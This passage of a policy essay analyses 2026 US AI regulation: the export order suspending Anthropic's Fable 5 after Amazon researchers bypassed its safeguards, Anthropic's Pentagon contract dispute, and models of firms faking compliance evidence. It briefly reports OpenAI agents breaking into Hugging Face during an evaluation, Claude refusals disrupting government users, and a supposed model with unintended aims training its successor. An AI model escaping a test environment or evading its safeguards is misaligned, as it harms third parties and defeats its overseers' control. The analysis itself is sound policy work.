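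Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called the Treasury Secretary on 11 June. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials that evening and the next morning. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. on 12 June and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat.

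Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the Commerce Department's letter as an order to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

The department can privately inform a company that it needs an export licence, and it has often done so to stop sales of chip-making equipment to particular Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* describes the breadth of this order as unprecedented because it covered foreigners everywhere. The letter relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.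 Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and didn't need to (S&P Global, 2026).

No published number or test triggered this order, which is why Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision "entirely arbitrary." An administration official described a capability threshold based on one company's model, telling Axios that the government did not see other companies' models as national security threats because they did not surpass the bar set by Mythos, and that anything at that level or above would have to go through the administration.

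### What the two sides said about the evidence

Anthropic argued that the workaround had exposed only a few minor, already known software flaws, and that other public models could find them too. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that several less capable models found the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and all eight models Anthropic tested could do the same. They included OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 and Anthropic's small model Haiku 4.5.

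Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but most of the models it named were sold to the public, so anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the comparison. Anthropic showed the report to the security expert Katie Moussouris, who told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with its contents. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed a letter calling the threat overstated, according to the law firm Spencer Fane.

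Officials gave several reasons for the order, and only some of them concerned what the model could do:

- **Capability.** They told Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that the workaround opened the full hacking abilities of Mythos.
- **Conduct.** David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had dismissed the problem and refused to fix it. A source close to the company denied that it had refused.
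- **Access.** The White House suspected that a group linked to China had used Mythos, as Albergotti (2026) reported in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*. Anthropic said officials had not raised this in their talks about Fable 5.

IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that a senior official told Politico the government turned to export controls only after officials had spent hours pleading with Anthropic to cooperate. Officials also thought Anthropic had failed to honour the executive order signed ten days earlier, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), though the order made cooperation voluntary.

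The two sides were partly arguing about different measurements. Anthropic compared what Amazon's researchers had obtained with what people could already get elsewhere. Officials were worried about what someone else might obtain the same way. Anthropic's comparison doesn't address that concern, because a safeguard that fails once on an easy task might also fail on a hard one. Anthropic's better argument was that testers, including the US and UK governments, had spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards without finding a method that worked broadly. The government did not publish its reasons or evidence, so outsiders could not judge whether it had a reply.

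Anthropic also had reasons to understate what Fable 5 could do and to overstate how well its safeguards worked. Its advertising made understating the model's abilities difficult, because it had said publicly in April that Mythos was dangerous and still describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting flaws than any other model.

### How the order ended

On 26 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations. Over 100 American companies and federal agencies got access, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

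Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also refuses more harmless programming requests. According to Spencer Fane's account of Lutnick's letter, Anthropic also committed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for future releases, and report malicious activity. Lutnick based the withdrawal on his department's evaluation of the risks the models "now" presented, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Neither side had to admit it had been wrong about the evidence. Similarly, the FDA closed its case against WHOOP without deciding whether the original blood pressure feature had been lawful.

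Anthropic is now working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for the severity of such workarounds. The scale would measure how far a workaround takes someone beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attack would still take, and how easily others could find the technique. Anthropic's comparison with rival models would have counted directly in its favour on this scale.

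The first criterion can miss a growing danger. If every company's models get better at hacking at the same speed, a leak from any one of them will always add little to what the others already offer, so the scores will stay low. A regulator would also need a fixed point of comparison, such as what a skilled attacker could do without AI.

### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

Two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to approved partners because it had "Mythos-like" capability, a source told Axios (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). Axios described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

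OpenAI agreed. On 26 June it opened GPT-5.6 to around 20 companies, whose participation the government had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI wrote only that it had told the government which companies were taking part. It said it did not want this process to become the long-term default, because the process kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those who defend computer systems.

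OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol below its critical level, so the government restricted it under a stricter standard than the company's, though outsiders don't know what that standard was. OpenAI's advertising supported the government's description. The company reported that on one hacking benchmark the model was competitive with a preview version of Mythos while using about a third as much output. The White House cleared the model for general release in July after technical testing (Holmberg 2026, *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*).

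The framework that Trump had ordered in June was ready in early August, but the White House did not publish it. People who attended a briefing could not scan or photograph the document. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), a covered model is closed-source, state-of-the-art and a risk to national security, but the last two terms are not clearly defined. One source summed up the definition for Axios as the government telling companies "you know what I mean". Closed-source means that the developer keeps the model on its own servers, so models that anyone can download are exempt. Fortune (2026) reported that much of the industry didn't know the thresholds or who the trusted partners were. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on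 AI Testing Framework* (2026).

A vague threshold is harder to design around than a published one. Nvidia could build a chip just under the October 2022 limits because it knew what they were. But a developer that can't find out what the threshold is may cross it unknowingly, and can't prove that it has stayed below it. It also has to trust officials to treat its competitors the same way. Many companies with less advanced models probably fall outside the framework, but they were not invited to the meetings where they could have confirmed this.

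The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is "voluntary" in name only, since every developer has seen what happened to Anthropic. The think tank often criticises Trump, but it accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It objects that a president can now decide in secret who gets a powerful model first, and could favour one party or company. It wants Congress to give the executive a temporary power to restrict a model, subject to public disclosure and court review.

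### METR's check on Anthropic's risk report

Third parties, as well as developers and governments, can provide evidence about a developer's models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on the danger that a model might automate AI research. METR (2026) published two versions of that review, the second of which accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make.

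METR promised to update the review again if Anthropic's revised text changed METR's opinion in any important way. This outside review therefore covers Anthropic's corrections as well as its original evidence.

The part METR reviewed concerns Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models, so METR's findings don't necessarily apply to stronger ones. Anthropic had already announced Mythos when METR published the review in May.

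If a model is safe mainly because it can't do much harm, the argument for its safety no longer applies when a more capable model replaces it. A regulator would have to check each new model, and would need access to internal material to do so properly. Under a rule based on the model's purpose, the regulator would get no warning that the argument had stopped applying, because the purpose might stay the same.

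### Regulating uses, developers or models

Opponents of capability thresholds usually want to regulate how people use AI instead. *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* (Perault, 2025), written for a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI startups, compares a model to a hammer. The law punishes a person who hurts someone with a hammer but does not restrict how hammers are made. Perault argues that most of the harms people fear from AI, such as fraud, discrimination and intimate images made without consent, are already illegal, and would give prosecutors more training and money to enforce the law. In Perault's view, rules based on how developers train their models would be harder on startups than on large companies, which can afford lawyers, and would not change whether a fraudster is liable.

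Stoica (2026), a computer scientist at Berkeley, argues in *We don't imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime* that no test before release can cover every task, tool and setting a model will encounter, and some of the tools don't exist yet. He would keep such tests as a baseline but rely mainly on continuous independent assessment of what systems do in practice, with duties that grow with a system's impact and autonomy. Stoica co-founded Arena, the company behind the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, so he has an interest in continuous evaluation. His comparison of AI to people is weaker than it looks, because society requires people to have a license before they fly airliners or handle explosives, and Stoica himself cites driving and medicine as activities that need a qualification first.

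Rules about uses can also be more burdensome than rules about models. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a 2025 Texas bill, HB 1709, that would have required risk plans and impact assessments for any AI system that could materially affect someone's access to a job, a loan or a similar service. A business that advertised a vacancy on social media might have needed an assessment, because an algorithm decided who saw the advertisement. This weakens the claim that regulating uses always costs less, though it does not count against Perault, who mostly wants to enforce existing laws.

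Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate large developers, for example any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development for general AI models. Officials can track spending more easily than the properties of models, and the companies at the frontier change less often than their products. A company also couldn't avoid a spending threshold by hiding a test result. The rules could cover dangers that don't come from any one model, such as poor vetting of staff or the theft of a secret training method. Their main precedent is bank regulation, since a failure in a bank's processes can make a safe product risky overnight.

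Under a spending trigger, the rules would not cover a company that spends $200 million, even if it copied the methods of larger companies and built a model with similar hacking abilities. The trigger also doesn't help a regulator judge whether a particular model is safe to release. SB 53 combines model-based and company-based rules by covering developers because of the models they train and reserving the heaviest duties for those with large revenues.

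Supporters of regulating models reply that somebody has to be able to stop a dangerous release. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* points out that the June executive order disclaims licensing but creates a government benchmark for dangerous abilities, which a licensing system would need. Anthropic took a similar position even as it complied with the order against it, saying that the government should have the power to block unsafe releases under a statute that is transparent, fair and "grounded in technical facts".

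### Harms that rules about use can miss

Perault's hammer comparison works when the police can find the person who swung the hammer. Hackers often work from abroad under false names, and on 12 June Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign. In his executive order, Trump already told prosecutors to prioritize crimes committed with AI, but prosecution comes after the damage and only if somebody identifies the culprit. That may be acceptable for ordinary fraud, since courts can order repayment and deter others, but it is a worse answer to an attack on a power grid.

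It is also hard to tell a hacker's purpose from a single request, because testing a company's defences and attacking them can look alike at first. OpenAI therefore reviews patterns across an account's conversations, and Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate workarounds. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, observes that companies that monitor users and judge their intentions become gatekeepers for the government, although their commercial interests may differ from the public's. A capability threshold can determine which companies must monitor users, so that the maker of a homework chatbot needn't read its customers' conversations for signs of espionage. Nobody can monitor the users of a model that people download and run on their own computers, and the White House framework exempts such models.

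Rules about use are also hard to apply to models that a company has not released. A developer may use its best model internally for months to write code and do AI research, with no customers and no advertised purpose for an inspector to check. Anthropic's most capable model in July 2026 was an internal model, slightly stronger overall than Mythos 5. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was a pilot study of the risk from agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. A purpose-based rule could reach some internal uses, such as a developer's trading on financial markets, an example from Ball and Ramakrishnan. It works poorly when the purpose is harmless but the model itself is dangerous, as when a model with aims its developer never intended helps to train its successor.

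Many capability rules also fail to cover internal use. The June order gives the government 30 days of access before a developer shares a model with trusted partners, and in August officials encouraged companies to submit models close to their public release. SB 53 goes further by requiring large developers to summarize for the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

The clearest case of harm from a model's own actions came in July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI was testing a model's abilities, a purpose no legislature would ban.

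Stoica's approach would at least deal with the aftermath, since he wants incident investigation and liability for what AI systems do. The breach prompted calls for public incident reporting, according to Axios, but Congress has passed no law on how companies should report such incidents or who should investigate them. The White House framework has no process for reporting them publicly either, and state laws don't cover what happened. But California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, Los Angeles Times, 2026).

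A capability threshold based on tests would not have prevented the attack either, because the agents broke out during the kind of test used to apply such a threshold. OpenAI needed to contain the agents before it knew their score. A duty to secure the testing could have applied in time if the law had based it on the developer's size or the compute it had used, both of which OpenAI knew before the evaluation started.

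## Purpose limits in frontier AI companies' contracts

Frontier AI companies also write purpose-based rules into their customer contracts. In early 2026 the US Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, told Anthropic to drop two such limits. Anthropic refused, and the department moved to bar Anthropic's products from military systems under two different laws. One court has found the move unlawful and another has upheld it.

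### How a usage policy works

A usage policy is a developer's list of purposes for which customers may not use its model. Customers must accept the policy before they get access. Anthropic's policy rules out "applications for which Claude has not been developed or is not ready", as quoted in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

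The developer can itself detect many breaches by commercial customers. Anthropic's safeguards monitor the commercial version of Claude in real time and sometimes intervene. The company can also cut customers off. Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that it gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party.

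Since March 2025 the department has used special models called Claude Gov through other companies' platforms. The policy for this military work was looser, allowing foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but it still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

Anthropic can't enforce those two limits technically. After it hands over a model, it can't see the prompts, change the model or switch it off. A monitor in Claude Gov scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic can't read the scores and the monitor can't block anything. If an officer used Claude for mass surveillance, Anthropic would probably find out only from a whistleblower, a contractor or a newspaper. It could then complain, sue for breach of contract or refuse to supply the next model, but the existing model would keep working.

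### The dispute over "any lawful use"

The limits caused little trouble for about two years. The department gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

That autumn Anthropic and the department discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a department platform. The department asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two exclusions. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every department contract for AI services.

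Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. Otherwise he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude suppliers whose products might expose it to spying or sabotage. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, pointing out that Hegseth was threatening to treat the company as a danger to national security and Claude as essential to it.

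On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and wrote that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal decision on 3 March. The next morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, emailed him about the latest draft contract, "I think we are very close here."

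### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts on 9 March.

| | Section 3252, a defence procurement law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk covered | An adversary may sabotage or subvert a national security system | Any person may sabotage or manipulate a product the government buys |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
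| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August | Lawful by 2 to 1, 25 September |
| Why the department acted, in the court's view | To punish Anthropic for criticising it in public | Anthropic refused a contract term the department considered essential |
| Chance to respond | Inadequate | Adequate |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that section 3252 is aimed at covert sabotage, not at a supplier that openly insists on contract terms. The department had claimed that Anthropic might have a back door into its models, but it retreated from this claim during the case and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings people can't fully inspect. That left officials' distrust of the company, which came mainly from its statements to the press, and Lin held that punishing those statements violated the First Amendment.

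Lin also found that the department had skipped required steps. Its regulations called for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while negotiating the contract. Hegseth's notices to Congress didn't discuss milder measures. Lin doubted that officials feared sabotage, since they kept negotiating with Anthropic and later discussed working with it on Mythos.

The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), upholding the Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao. According to *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026), the majority noted that restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The two sides had also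 disagreed over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation then under way. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (Reuters, 2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. The majority concluded that the president and the secretary must weigh such risks.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over the 2018 Act's definition of a supply chain risk, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the hearing in May, she had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach" and said she saw no "evidence of maliciousness" by the company, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Her remarks suggest she thinks the government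 can exclude a supplier as a supply chain risk only if the supplier means harm. Katsas answered that a model could still be unpredictable.

The main legal dispute is now whether the 2018 Act requires malice. Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, while Congress's own words point to different threats. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling lets the secretary act against any contractor "absent any evidence of hostility or bad motive", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that it would probably agree, because it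 had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The two courts also focused on different kinds of restriction. Lin concentrated on the contract, while the appeals court majority gave weight to behaviour that Anthropic builds into its models. Only the built-in behaviour can make Claude refuse a request. In the San Francisco case, the government repeatedly cited Claude's refusal of some prompts at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. The agency was using the commercial model, and Anthropic helped to fix the problem.

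The department can look for such refusals when it tests each new Claude model before approving it. No test can guarantee that a model, whether Anthropic's or a competitor's, will never refuse at a bad moment. If unpredictability alone justified exclusion, the department could exclude every AI supplier. The majority's reasoning therefore seems to depend on Anthropic's refusal of the contract term. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, complains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as a supply chain risk.

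### Anthropic's grounds for the two exclusions

Anthropic rejects mass domestic surveillance mainly on principle, and its objection, like the ACLU's to the polygraph, doesn't depend on how accurate the technology is. Amodei calls such surveillance "incompatible with democratic values". He notes that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and that AI could assemble them into a picture of any person's life.

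Anthropic's objection to fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human involvement, is mainly about reliability. Amodei writes that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" but that today's models are not reliable enough to power them. He says the department did not accept Anthropic's offer to work on improving them. Wittes (2026), in the Lawfare column *The Situation*, concludes that the objection is "not a point of principle". The exclusion works like a minimum performance standard that Claude has not met, though Anthropic has not said how well it would have to perform.

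Choosing that score would be difficult, because the base rate matters here too. If 100 of a town's 10,000 people were combatants, a weapon that correctly identified 99% of combatants and 99% of civilians would attack 99 combatants and 99 civilians. A supplier that opposed such weapons on moral grounds could also understate its model's reliability to keep the exclusion, and a department that wanted them could overstate it.

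The two grounds partly overlap. In emails to the department, Amodei also called Claude unsafe for mass surveillance because it might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. A better model could remove that concern, but not the one about democracy.

Some objections to autonomous weapons would also apply no matter how accurate the weapons were. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, a guest post by anonymous readers, argues that human soldiers are a check on a leader who gives illegal orders, such as an order to shoot protesters. Robots that always obeyed would remove this check.

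### Who should decide what the military may do

The Pentagon argues that the elected president and Congress, rather than Anthropic's unelected managers, should decide which lawful uses of AI are open to the military, whether or not either exclusion is wise. If each supplier could forbid some lawful uses, commanders would have to follow a different list for each product, and disputes could arise in the middle of an operation. Michael says Anthropic told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time to ask for an exception. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty such limits create for the military. *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (Parloff, 2026) reports that at the July hearing the government also raised the concern that Anthropic might build in undisclosed guardrails reflecting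 its private morality.

These are good reasons to buy from another company. Anthropic accepted that the department makes military decisions, and it offered to help with the move to a new supplier. The same reasons are weaker support for the designation because, as Lin noted, the department could already remove Claude through its ordinary purchasing powers. The department replied that those powers would not cover the risk of Anthropic working as a subcontractor. Lin found that Michael had not mentioned this problem in the memo and that existing rules on subcontractors appeared to address it.

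Critics also reply that "any lawful use" leaves wide gaps, because Congress has not decided many of the relevant questions. Astral Codex Ten describes several:

- **Purchased data.** Agencies may analyse most data they buy from companies, with an exception for some phone location records. Cost used to limit this, but AI can read millions of messages cheaply.
- **Incidental collection.** An agency that taps a cable to find foreign communications may keep the American data it picks up along the way, and may then search it for particular people.
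- **Autonomous weapons.** The main rule is the department's own Directive 3000.09, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" without defining "appropriate". The department can also rewrite the directive.

A contract for "any lawful use" therefore lets the customer widen some of its own permissions without asking the supplier or Congress. This weakens the argument that elected legislators set the limits, though the president who controls the department is also elected.

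Anthropic's exclusions are unclear too. Wittes points out that "mass surveillance" is not a term in American surveillance law. It could cover cameras that match visitors' faces at the Pentagon's entrance, or the tracking of a disease. He would limit the term to covert bulk collection of data on Americans without a warrant or similar legal process, and would let Claude analyse data that others had collected. His version is easier to apply, but it would permit much of what Amodei fears, because in Amodei's example the AI analyses records the government has bought.

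### The terms OpenAI accepted

A few hours after Hegseth announced the designation, he and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced an agreement in principle. The terms that OpenAI first published let the department use its models "for all lawful purposes". OpenAI said that its own limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons would still hold. Astral Codex Ten disputes each of its reasons:

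| OpenAI's reason | Objection |
|---|---|
| The contract refers to the laws and policies in force when the parties signed it | Its opening clause allows all lawful purposes without fixing a date, so a later change in the law could widen them |
| The models run only in the cloud, not on the weapons themselves | A model in the cloud could steer a drone remotely |
| OpenAI controls its own safety software | OpenAI has published too little about the software for outsiders to judge it |
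| OpenAI's staff stay involved | The military is unlikely to give them a real part in sensitive work |

The strength of OpenAI's limits depends mostly on whether its safety software blocks lawful requests that cross them. If it does, OpenAI can enforce its limits better than Anthropic could enforce its contract, but the software would be the kind of built-in restriction that worried the appeals court majority. If it doesn't, OpenAI has accepted what Anthropic refused. Amodei, whose company competes with OpenAI, called the arrangement "safety theater" in an internal memo that later leaked.

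### A purpose limit with no statute behind it

The people a usage policy protects have no say in it. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a person can sue a company that obtains their credit report for a forbidden purpose. But an American whose movements the military analysed with Claude would not be a party to Anthropic's contract and probably couldn't enforce it. Anthropic could also drop the exclusion at any time, as it dropped most of the others during the negotiations.

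Even if Anthropic won completely in court, that would not restore its limits either. Lin protected Anthropic from punishment for defending them, but she did not require the department to accept them or to buy Claude. The department can still insist on "any lawful use" and contract only with companies that agree.

The limit is expensive for a company that holds to it alone. Anthropic told the San Francisco court that the government's measures could cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars, and OpenAI took its place within hours. A government can also punish a supplier in ways that an ordinary customer can't. In June, the government used export controls against Anthropic in a separate dispute.

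Congress could turn the two exclusions into law. This would address the Pentagon's main objection, because elected officials would have chosen the limits. The law would also bind the department whichever company's model it used. Congress would have to define mass surveillance more precisely than Anthropic did. It would also need inspectors with the clearance to see how the military uses these models, and Anthropic's contract never provided for such inspectors.

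## Comparing the two kinds of rule when evidence can be faked

If Congress banned mass surveillance with AI, inspectors would depend largely on records the military keeps about itself. If it instead required surveillance software to reach a certain accuracy, inspectors would depend on test results. Either kind of evidence can be faked, so a legislature that expects some cheating has to consider how often each would be faked and how much harm that would do.

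### A model with invented numbers

A small calculation shows how the two questions fit together. All its numbers are invented for illustration.

Suppose companies want to sell many AI systems for one use, such as judging job applicants. Half of the systems are good and half are bad. Each good system that reaches the market brings a benefit of 1, and each bad one causes a loss of 2. The legislature can either test every system or ban the use.

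The test passes 90% of the good systems and 10% of the bad ones. The good systems that pass add 0.5 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.45 per system tested, and the bad ones that pass subtract 0.5 × 0.1 × 2 = 0.10. If nobody cheats, testing is worth 0.35 per system.

Now let some makers cheat. An honest test would fail 90% of the bad systems, which are 45% of all systems. If a share m of these fake a pass, each one costs 2, so testing loses another 0.45 × 2 × m:

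value of testing = 0.35 − 0.9m

A perfectly enforced ban keeps every system off the market, good or bad, so it is worth 0. It is better than testing once m exceeds 0.35 ÷ 0.9, or about 39%. Below that, testing is better even though many cheats get through, because the ban also blocks the good systems.

Some makers will escape the ban by misdeclaring their purpose. Nobody tests these systems, so half of them are good and half bad, and each is worth 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.5 on average. If a share e of all systems escapes:

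value of the ban = −0.5e

At e = 30% the ban is worth −0.15, and it is better than testing only once m exceeds about 56%.

The result changes if a bad system causes a loss of 10 instead of 2. Testing is then worth −0.05 − 4.5m and the ban −4.5e. Even if no one cheats, testing does slightly more harm than good, because the harm from the few bad systems that pass exceeds the benefit from the good ones. Cheating now lowers the value of both rules by the same amount, 4.5 times the share that cheats, so the choice depends almost wholly on which evidence is easier to fake.

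| Share of systems that escape the ban (e) | Ban is better if m exceeds (loss of 2) | Ban is better if m exceeds (loss of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39% | Always better |
| 10% | 44% | 9% |
| 30% | 56% | 29% |
| 60% | 72% | 59% |

The model assumes that makers of good and bad systems misdeclare their purpose equally often. If only makers of bad systems did so, and 30% of them escaped the ban, then at a loss of 2 the ban would be worth −0.3 and would be better only if m exceeded 72%. The model also holds m and e fixed, although both would fall if inspections or penalties increased.

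It also treats an accurate system as a benefit, so it doesn't apply to people who object to the use itself, as the ACLU did with the polygraph.

### Two simulations of firms that cheat

Nobody knows the real value of m for AI systems, partly because successful cheating goes undetected. Two papers from 2026 study cheating by simulating it.

Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, simulate a company that sends a regulator a figure about its system every six months for six years. They took the timing from the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires such reports from large online platforms. In each of the 12 rounds the company reports a share between 0 and 1 and the number of people it covers. The regulator checks some rounds against the true share and flags a gap that is too large to be chance:

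largest gap tolerated = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Here p is the reported share and n is the number of people the report covers. At p = 0.5, the regulator tolerates a gap of about 0.03 when n is 1,000 and about 0.10 when n is 100.

The simulated company can cheat in five ways. It can report an old value, add 0.05 to every report, or pick the highest of five estimates. It can also shrink the sample from 1,000 people to 100 when its true share is low and then add 0.05, or add 0.05 only in rounds it knows nobody will check. The regulator can respond by checking once, checking every third round, checking on four randomly chosen dates, checking every third round with a minimum sample of 500, or making a few checks and then checking constantly after a suspicious gap.

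Adding 0.05 every time failed against all five policies, always at the first check. Shrinking the sample fooled every policy except the one that required a minimum sample size. The regulator that escalated noticed the gap and checked every later round, but each gap was still within the tolerance for 100 people. Cheating only between known checks fooled all five policies. Random dates didn't prevent this because the company had seen them in advance. In all 30 runs, a regulator that kept the random dates secret caught both simple strategies tested.

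A regulator could adopt secret dates and a minimum sample at little expense, but the minimum sample would also flag an honest company that really has only 100 users in some group.

*When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (Xufeng He, 2026) uses simulated markets to study whether firms move closer to a legal limit when the rule is more precise. The 80 firms in each market learn by trial and error, and by copying profitable competitors, which of seven strategies earns the most. The strategies range from doing more than the law requires to openly breaking it. Under a vague rule, 36.7% of the firms ended up just inside the limit. Under a precise, machine-readable rule, 41.1% did, harm to consumers rose from 0.175 to 0.202 on the simulation's own scale, and open violations became more common.

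Adjusting the limit whenever harm rose reduced harm to 0.194 but hardly changed how many firms sat near the limit. Combining random audits with a check on actual harm cut the share of firms near the limit to 38.0% and harm to 0.177, without a larger audit budget. The check accounted for nearly all of the reduction in harm, since harm rose to 0.197 without it but only to 0.179 without the randomness. Even the best design only brought harm back to about its level under the vague rule.

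The simulation's result fits Nvidia's decision to design chips just under a published limit. But the simulation leaves out the burdens of a vague rule, which AI developers faced under the unpublished White House framework.

Both simulations show that certain tricks could work, but not that firms use them. Burnat and Davidson's simulated company has no profits or fines to weigh, so the results can't show which trick a real firm would choose, or how often. Their regulator also learns the true figure whenever it checks, but nobody could learn the true figure for honesty in a job interview. Xufeng He chose the cost, profit and harm of each strategy and assumed that a precise rule also makes firms adapt and copy each other faster. With only the enforcement signal made more precise, 37.6% of firms ended up near the limit instead of 41.3%, so most of the effect came from the other assumptions.

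Dave and colleagues describe their simulation of AI benchmarks as a way to generate hypotheses, not predictions, and that fairly describes these two as well. Neither simulates a misdeclared purpose, so they provide some information about m but none about e.

### What it takes to fake a purpose or a score

The evidence for comparing m and e has to come from real cases. The most important details in each case are how many people must take part in the lie and who can check it.

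| Evidence | How to fake it | Who must take part | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose: documents | Rewrite the terms, the label or the stated reason | One person | Anyone who can compare them with the marketing or the use |
| Purpose: marketing | Advertise a harmless use and mention the real one in private | Sales staff, and customers who keep quiet | Customers, competitors, journalists, regulators |
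| Purpose: observed use | Delete or falsify logs, or stop during an inspection | The staff who use the system | A regulator with access to the logs |
| Performance: sample | Choose easy or familiar cases, or hard ones to look weak | A few technical staff | A tester with new cases |
| Performance: cut-off | Report the cut-off that gives the best figure | One person, often lawfully | Anyone with the raw scores and the right answers |
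| Performance: test conditions | Make the product behave differently during a test | A few engineers | A tester who uses the ordinary product in ordinary conditions |

Documents are the easiest evidence on the list to falsify. That is why the FDA did not accept WHOOP's disclaimers, and why the European Commission's draft guidelines disregard an exclusion that the provider's marketing contradicts. Marketing is harder to fake because a company that sells software for a forbidden use must somehow tell customers what the software does, and any of them may keep the presentation. Volkswagen, by contrast, could falsify its emissions figures without telling its customers, who were among the people it deceived.

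A company that openly sells a product for a forbidden purpose therefore has difficulty hiding that purpose, so e should be fairly low. This advantage disappears when the user is the one hiding the purpose, because the user has nothing to advertise.

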